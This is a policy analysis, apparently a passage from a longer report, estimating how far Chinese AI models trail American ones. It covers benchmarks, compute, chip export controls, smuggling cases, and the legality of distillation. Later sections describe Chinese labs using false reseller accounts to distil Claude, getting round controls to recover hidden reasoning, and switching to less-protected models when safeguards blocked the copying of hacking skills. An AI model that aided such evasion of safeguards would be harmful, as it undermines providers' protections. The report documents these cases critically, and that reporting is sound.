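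The two methods can give different lags because American models improve in jumps rather than steadily. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, its successor scores 157 in July, and a Chinese model scores 152 in September. Date matching gives a lag of two months, because no American model had reached 152 before July. But the Chinese model is five points below the best American one, which is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year.

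Real estimates differ in the same way. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. The four-month figure is roughly the age of an open model's closed equivalent. The seven-month figure is more useful to someone who expects to face the best American model available at the time.

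Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so that lag meant they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. Open models were doubling theirs every 3.9 months and would catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued, but the trends are too short to support that forecast.

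### The latest estimates

The AI researcher Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using date matching. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads the United States by nearly three months on this measure among models that anyone can download.

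Other tests show a longer lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch also found a gap of about seven months between open and closed models on a very different skill, working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

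An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which compared countries directly, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Raschka's figure of three months is below that range, but he used a different scale, so comparing the two figures isn't enough to conclude that the gap is the smallest ever.

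Evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch's later estimate is at the top of the new range, so the narrowing may have stopped. Epoch's estimate of the general gap for open models rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

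Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, prompted the boldest claims that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking by Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and cost 40% less. The article suggested that America's supposed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a more technical commentary, called K3 the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1. But Axios' headline was an exaggeration, since Interconnects also noted that two American models still beat K3 on a widely used index of general ability.

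### What the US government's tests found

The main official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of its newer documents use the name CAISSI.

In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. Two months later CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models. It also saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector, because more Chinese companies were reaching the level of the country's best models. A lead over several companies is harder to protect than a lead over one, since any of them might make the next advance.

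CAISI first published a lag in months in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it found to be about eight months behind the United States and similar to OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then calculates the model's chance of success from the difference. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of succeeding at the same task.

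GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times better, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A model eight months behind may therefore often fail on hard tasks that the leading model usually solves.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, gave scores for two Chinese and several American models. The table shows the scores, in per cent, on seven of its nine benchmarks.

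| Task (benchmark) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | no score | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
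| Olympiad science problems (FrontierScience) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones in mathematics and science but are far behind in hacking and in one of the two software tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and similar in cyber skills to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

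Later in July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 on cyber tasks only. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared within days of the claim that America's lead had gone. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. In 41 tasks it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in about 20.

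The same paper scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier. A difference of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, but the gaps between Chinese and American models on that test are much larger.

By early December, GLM-5.3 was the newest Chinese model that CAISI had assessed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and reaches a similar view. Raschka's three-month estimate was based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had not been officially assessed.

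CAISI might have a reason to make American models look good, because the Commerce Department also promotes American technology and runs the chip controls. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the DeepSeek V4 results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. The British institute's separate tests also found a lag of several months. A more reasonable complaint is that CAISI leaves out some findings. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote in August that it no longer published its results on how Chinese models spread Communist Party messages. Khanna (2026) also said the capability lag might be only three to six months.

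### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
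| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, task length | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The table lists several lags for GLM-5.2, from 3.4 to about six months. The model was the same each time, so the difference comes from the choice of tests and of American models for comparison. For the same reason, the fall from CAISI's estimate of eight months in May to Raschka's of three in December is not good evidence that Chinese AI closed the gap by five months.

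DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. One likely cause of the difference is that developers train their models to do well on well-known tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and CAISI included tests whose questions were not public. On one of these, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. V4 Pro was only about 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified test, but 34 points behind on the private PortBench.

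That pattern doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the test questions, because OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 Pro, with 73% on the public software test and 41% on the private one. PortBench may be harder in ways that favour the largest models. Still, private tests are a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work than a developer's own list.

Easy tests can also hide a gap. When every model scores between 97% and 100% in a mathematics contest, even a much better model can lead by at most three percentage points. In 2023 researchers tested the most advanced models largely with simple multiple-choice questions, as SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, points out. Over a long period, a fixed set of tests can therefore be too hard to separate the early models or too easy to separate the later ones.

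Nearly all the estimates leave out models that companies haven't released. CAISI's July figures include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 but 36 points behind Mythos Preview. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between laboratories is wider than the public lag, and could be several months wider than Raschka's figure, but outsiders can't measure it.

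CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers can't do that, so for them the cyber gap between Chinese and American models may be smaller than it was in CAISI's tests. The Decoder suggests that the safeguards may also have kept advanced hacking skills out of the material Chinese developers could copy, which would help explain why the cyber gap is wider than the general one.

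CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost. A company that processes millions of routine documents may prefer a model that is six months behind but half the price, while a company looking for a subtle flaw in a bank's software may not.

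Users can also run a cheap model more than once. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best public American models did so in six or seven. If K3's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, a user who could pay for ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too small a sample to rely on, but the calculation shows why average scores can understate what a user can achieve by trying repeatedly.

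Finally, many of the estimates compare open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons have given similar results because China makes the best open-weight models and the United States makes the best closed ones. If Chinese companies kept their strongest models closed, or Beijing went ahead with its proposed limits on exporting frontier models, the open-weight lag would grow even if Chinese laboratories were catching up.

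### Computing power

The compute gap is harder to measure than the model gap. A 2025 Federal Reserve analysis put about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in the United States and 14% in China. These figures are uncertain because companies don't publish full lists of their chips, and Chinese companies with restricted chips have good reason to hide them. The figures also count capacity by location, so China's share excludes what Chinese companies rent abroad.

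China's own chip production is smaller still. In estimates David Feith gave the Senate, Huawei's 2026 output is about 1% to 2% of America's. Other Chinese companies also make chips, so the national figure must be higher, but production on that scale could support far less than 14% of the world's capacity. Chinese AI therefore still depends heavily on foreign chips that companies bought earlier, rent abroad or import now.

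The shortage affects Chinese companies' customers as well as their researchers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot then planned to release the model's weights. Open release is partly a way round the shortage, because it lets other organisations run the model on their own chips.

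This may explain how China's models can be only a few months behind when it has about a fifth of the compute. A laboratory needs many chips to train a model, but only for a limited time, and it can use fewer if it follows methods that others have already shown to work. Serving the model requires chips every day, and the number needed grows with the number of users. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about five times as many copies. That would matter for any work that benefits from running more copies, such as searching software for flaws or running experiments.

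### Changing rules on Nvidia's chips

American policy on chip sales has reversed several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington bars sales to China of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs slower versions for China, including the H800. |
| October 2023 | Washington bars the H800 as well. Nvidia designs the weaker H20. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales. |
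| July–August 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again, and Nvidia agrees to give the government 15% of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government. |
| May 2026 | About ten Chinese companies have permission to buy the H200, but none has received any. |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens the limits, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. |

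The changes make it hard to judge whether the controls work. Chips that companies bought legally stay useful after the rules change. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. V3's success shows that the early rules left Chinese developers with good hardware, but it is weak evidence about what stricter rules would do. Beijing also steered buyers away from the H200, so some of the shortage in 2026 was China's own choice.

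### What is known about smuggling

Court cases leave little doubt that some restricted chips have reached China illegally. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Their guilty pleas are much stronger evidence than an indictment would be. From October 2024 to May 2025, the scheme used false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

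At about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,300 chips. That is more than twice the number DeepSeek reported using for V3, so a single smuggling ring could supply a serious laboratory. But it is a tiny fraction of the millions of chips that American companies obtain each year. The total amount of smuggling is unknown because prosecutors see only the schemes that investigators uncover. The Hao Global case didn't establish that any leading Chinese laboratory had trained a model on the chips.

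American officials have accused DeepSeek of getting round the export controls on chips, but they have not proved it. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior official as saying that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to do so. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line, which China is not allowed to buy. The official declined to say how the US government got this information.

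These claims could well be true. DeepSeek has a motive, the smuggling routes exist, and intelligence agencies often can't reveal a source. But nobody has tested the claims in court or published records that outsiders could check. They are enough to justify investigating DeepSeek, but not to state that its models' performance came from smuggled chips.

### Is China the "most capable competitor"?

The measurements support ODNI's phrase fairly well. On Epoch's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so China is a competitor rather than the leader. The Federal Reserve's figures show that countries other than America and China together have only about 12% of high-end computing capacity, less than China has alone. Chinese companies also make the best open-weight models, and CAISI found several of them near the top. Most of these tests compare only China and America, so they give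 less direct evidence that China is ahead of every other country, but no third country's models appear near the top of the rankings.

The House Homeland Security Committee went a little further in November 2026, describing the "near-frontier performance" of Chinese models. That fits Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag on general tests but overstates Chinese models' hacking ability, since K3 completed the simulated attack far less often than the best American models. The committee also argued that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. That would help explain how China got so close, but it doesn't change the test scores.

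These estimates put a number on the US lead, which ODNI did not. A safety rule that delayed new American models by three months would erase the whole lead by Raschka's estimate and slightly less than half of it by Epoch's cyber estimate.

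## How much Chinese AI owes to copying and theft

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies have copied from American AI models on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how much this helped them. US security agencies call copying the "core" of six Chinese companies' strategy, while several independent researchers think it explains only part of their progress.

Most of the copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another model. This differs from stealing a model because the developer never gets the other model's code or parameters.

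### How distillation works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it writes each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for each token is

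L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w, q(w) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, and the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss is about 0.60, and it would fall to about 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

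Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that Chinese developers can't train on the full probabilities from Claude or ChatGPT, because the companies don't send them to customers. Developers can still collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on them, which means training an already trained model further on chosen examples. The loss for each token then reduces to −log q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. In the example, that is about 0.51, and the student learns nothing about how the teacher's probabilities for Sydney and Melbourne compare.

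The most valuable answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which shows the student how to reach a result. American companies now hide or summarise much of that reasoning, partly to make copying harder.

A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student generates several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and training makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. This takes more of the developer's own computing power, since the student generates all the answers.

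Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Some also use it on rivals' models. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

The American complaint is therefore mainly about access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and American companies' terms have long forbidden customers to use outputs to build competing models. Chinese laboratories get round these restrictions through resellers, which open large numbers of accounts under false identities and replace any that the American companies ban. The resellers pass on the laboratories' requests mixed with those of ordinary customers.

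### The accusations, February to September 2026

OpenAI began complaining about DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after the release of R1. Defense One (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models. Google documented similar activity that month without naming anyone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, updated the company's figures.

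| Laboratory | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days, June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days, March and April |

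Anthropic's case for who was responsible is fairly specific. It matched technical details of some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The think tank SCSP says in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that readers should treat the earlier figures as the provider's allegations rather than verified counts.

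The September figures are also a poor measure of training data. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but may have used others only to serve customers.

In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" distillation, but he named no companies. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would require the government to identify the copiers and would authorise sanctions.

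In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. According to Fedasiuk, Kratsios said the next day that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published the fullest official accusation, a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that China's embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on the country's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

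### Testing the advisory

The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and later updated both. The table compares the release dates of the American models with those of the original and updated DeepSeek models.

| Model in the advisory | Released | Earliest DeepSeek version it could have helped train |
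|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March–April 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
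| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Of the 12 models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o certainly existed when DeepSeek trained the original V3 and R1. If "GPT-4 Mini" means GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, then it did too. Four of the 12 came out after R1's last update, and at least three came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this distillation ended.

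All 12 could have contributed to some later version of V3, so the agencies may well have an accurate list of the models DeepSeek was using. But they got the dates wrong or didn't separate the versions. This matters because the original R1 alarmed Washington in January 2025, and most of the models on the list can't have contributed to it.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. They are right that it wasn't the full cost. DeepSeek's V3 report said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Most of the American models on the list didn't exist when DeepSeek published that report.

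The list for Moonshot has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets anyone build on it, so Moonshot needed no false accounts to use it. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic should know more about this than anyone, but its September account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't mention Fable and describes requests that went mostly to its Opus models. The government may have other evidence, perhaps from the platform Kratsios described.

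The agencies say distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development, and cite the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. Those are good evidence that the companies value distillation, but to show that it is the core, the agencies would need to know what share of a model's training came from American outputs, or how much worse the model would have been without them. They give neither figure. Even a supporter of sanctions, writing in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* in the months before the advisory, conceded that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

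The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which means a probability of 55–80% if they were using ODNI's scale. They stated this judgement in the summary and again at the start of the section on attribution, but gave no reason for it in either place.

The claim that Beijing knew about the distillation is also modest. The Next Web stressed that knowing about it isn't the same as directing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further and described distillation as something Beijing tacitly encouraged but didn't direct.

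The relayed requests are a reason to doubt that the Chinese government closely controlled the campaign. According to Anthropic, they included surveillance footage from a user probably linked to the Chinese military, who thought they were using Kimi. A government managing the campaign is unlikely to have wanted that footage to reach an American company. The Chinese government could still have known that Chinese laboratories were copying American models, since American companies had been saying so publicly for more than a year.

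### How much text the laboratories took

If the 16 million exchanges in the February figures averaged roughly 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens during pretraining, the first and longest stage, when a model learns language and general knowledge from an enormous amount of text. The Claude data would be about 0.2% of that total, too little to have replaced pretraining.

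Fine-tuning needs far less text than pretraining. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples, mostly from its own models, for the main fine-tuning of R1. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times as many, so a laboratory could take an amount of text that is tiny by pretraining standards and still have plenty for the later stages of training.

The 2,000-token average is an assumption. Interconnects used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, because coding tasks tend to be long, and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That would be 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining data and about 7 to 20 times the size of a 20-billion-token fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an American open model that the site's author, Nathan Lambert, helped to build. Lambert thought that amount could meaningfully improve a model.

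DeepSeek's share in February was tiny. At 2,000 tokens each, its 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model, V4. Sokhansanj similarly argued in July that DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers, yet seemed to have distilled Claude far less than its rivals.

Anthropic's September report weakens this argument, because Anthropic counted 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July as in the whole earlier campaign. But US government testers had already evaluated V4 Pro in May, so the July exchanges can't explain that model's performance. They may matter more for DeepSeek's next release.

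Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 300 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens each, or 1.5 trillion at 10,000, which is a tenth of V3's pretraining data. The higher figure probably overstates the useful text, because each new request in a long coding task usually repeats the conversation so far, and a simple count includes the same words many times.

### How much distillation adds

DeepSeek's R1 report contains one of the clearest experiments on copying, with R1 as the model being copied. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. That copy scored 47% on a school mathematics contest. DeepSeek fine-tuned another copy on R1's answers, and it scored about 73%. For a small model with a much stronger one to learn from, copying worked better than practice and took less computing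 power.

Copying can also give a false impression of progress. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they reported that human raters were impressed at first, because the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style. But the models showed little improvement on knowledge and reasoning tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

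Neither experiment reflects the position of a company close to the frontier, whose model already has most of the teacher's abilities. Such a company has less to gain overall, but it may gain quickly in a particular skill. Lambert calls the benefits "very jagged". A laboratory with little experience of training agents could improve a lot by copying a model that works well as an agent. But training on a strong teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, and it takes research to understand why.

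Reinforcement learning, which the best models now depend on heavily, also limits what a laboratory can copy. Another company's model can supply the problems or grade the answers, but Lambert notes that the model being trained has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power.

Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions for fraud, thinks distillation explains less than many people in Washington would like to believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and believes Moonshot did its own work on teams of cooperating agents. He thinks ending the distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

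Anthropic makes the strongest case that copying matters. It wrote in February that the laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it said its own research had found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. The research also found that better reasoning carried over to subjects the copied exchanges barely mentioned, including biology and hacking. Anthropic gave no measurements for these findings, so they are hard to compare with the other evidence.

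Kratsios made a more limited claim than the agencies later did. He conceded in his memo that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. He argued that they let foreign companies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker results on some private tests are consistent with this, but they have other possible explanations.

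The timing of China's progress weakens the case that copying was the main cause. By SCSP's reading of a chart of Epoch AI's index, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The campaigns described in the advisory began in "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing happened before them or in their first months. But Chinese laboratories could have copied earlier without anyone noticing. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it hadn't added them deliberately. SCSP also warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

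One case offers better evidence about hacking in particular. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought were less well protected. GLM-5.3 became the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. This supports the suggestion that safeguards partly explain why Chinese models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. It also suggests that copying helped at least one company catch up, though it doesn't show how good GLM-5.3 would have been without copying.

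Chinese companies also used Claude for work other than distillation. Alibaba used it to build training environments and study new model designs, and MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software. These companies were using Claude much as American engineers do, and losing access would slow their research even if they never trained on its output.

On this evidence, distillation has probably shortened the later stages of training for several Chinese companies, especially in coding and tool use. It doesn't account for their pretraining or much of their engineering, and nobody has shown how many months it saves. The agencies haven't published enough evidence to justify the word "core".

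The effect of distillation should become clearer if American companies succeed in blocking it. In November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But Washington had just restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and the article attributed the delay to both. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast is about chips, so a longer American lead in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove that distillation had kept the lead short before.

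The newsletter Interconnected predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Alibaba, one of those large companies, ran by far the biggest copying campaign Anthropic has measured. It may have copied more simply because it had the resources to, even if it needed copying less.

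### Whether it is theft

Politicians usually call distillation theft. Sokhansanj, in the most detailed legal analysis of the question, argues that distillation itself is not theft but that some of the conduct around it may well be illegal.

Breaking a website's terms of use is normally a breach of contract, not theft. Copyright also gives the American companies little protection, because distillation doesn't copy their software. American law protects text only if a human author contributed enough to it, which rules out most of what a model writes by itself.

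Trade-secret law is a better fit, but it protects only information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of online insurance quotes that were individually public but came from a private database. Sokhansanj thinks distillation is too different for the case to help, because a distiller doesn't rebuild a database or copy code.

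Sokhansanj wrote in July that his position would change if distillers could obtain complete hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic reported that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had got round its controls and recovered reasoning that Claude would otherwise have summarised. Anthropic had tried to keep that reasoning secret, and ordinary customers couldn't see it. The trade-secret argument is therefore stronger than it was when Sokhansanj rejected it, although no court has yet accepted it.

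The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may be more useful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to see information doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But getting past a barrier to reach the information can break it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials to extract protected records from a public website.

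Resellers that use stolen access keys, or open new accounts after a ban, resemble the defendants in *Cuomo* more than the one in *Van Buren*. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the laboratories knew about their suppliers' methods. That would probably be easier with MiniMax, because Anthropic says it set up its own reseller through a shell company.

American companies also face a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on text and images from across the internet, often without permission. Authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for it. Musk responded to the February accusations by calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

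Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* replies that the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of false accounts to get past deliberate restrictions. It adds that American courts can hold AI companies responsible for infringing copyright. The US government also has its own interest in keeping advanced AI away from the Chinese military, regardless of the companies' past behaviour.

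The last reply is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the companies' innocence. The argument about false accounts is good too, but it applies to the fraud rather than the training. The hypocrisy charge therefore counts against any company that claims to own whatever others learn from its model's answers. Sokhansanj fears that such a right would protect a few large companies from competition after they have benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data.

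### Theft that a jury has confirmed, and the theft of weights

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is much closer to the ordinary meaning of theft. From 2022 he copied confidential Google files to a personal account. The files covered the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still working at Google, he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

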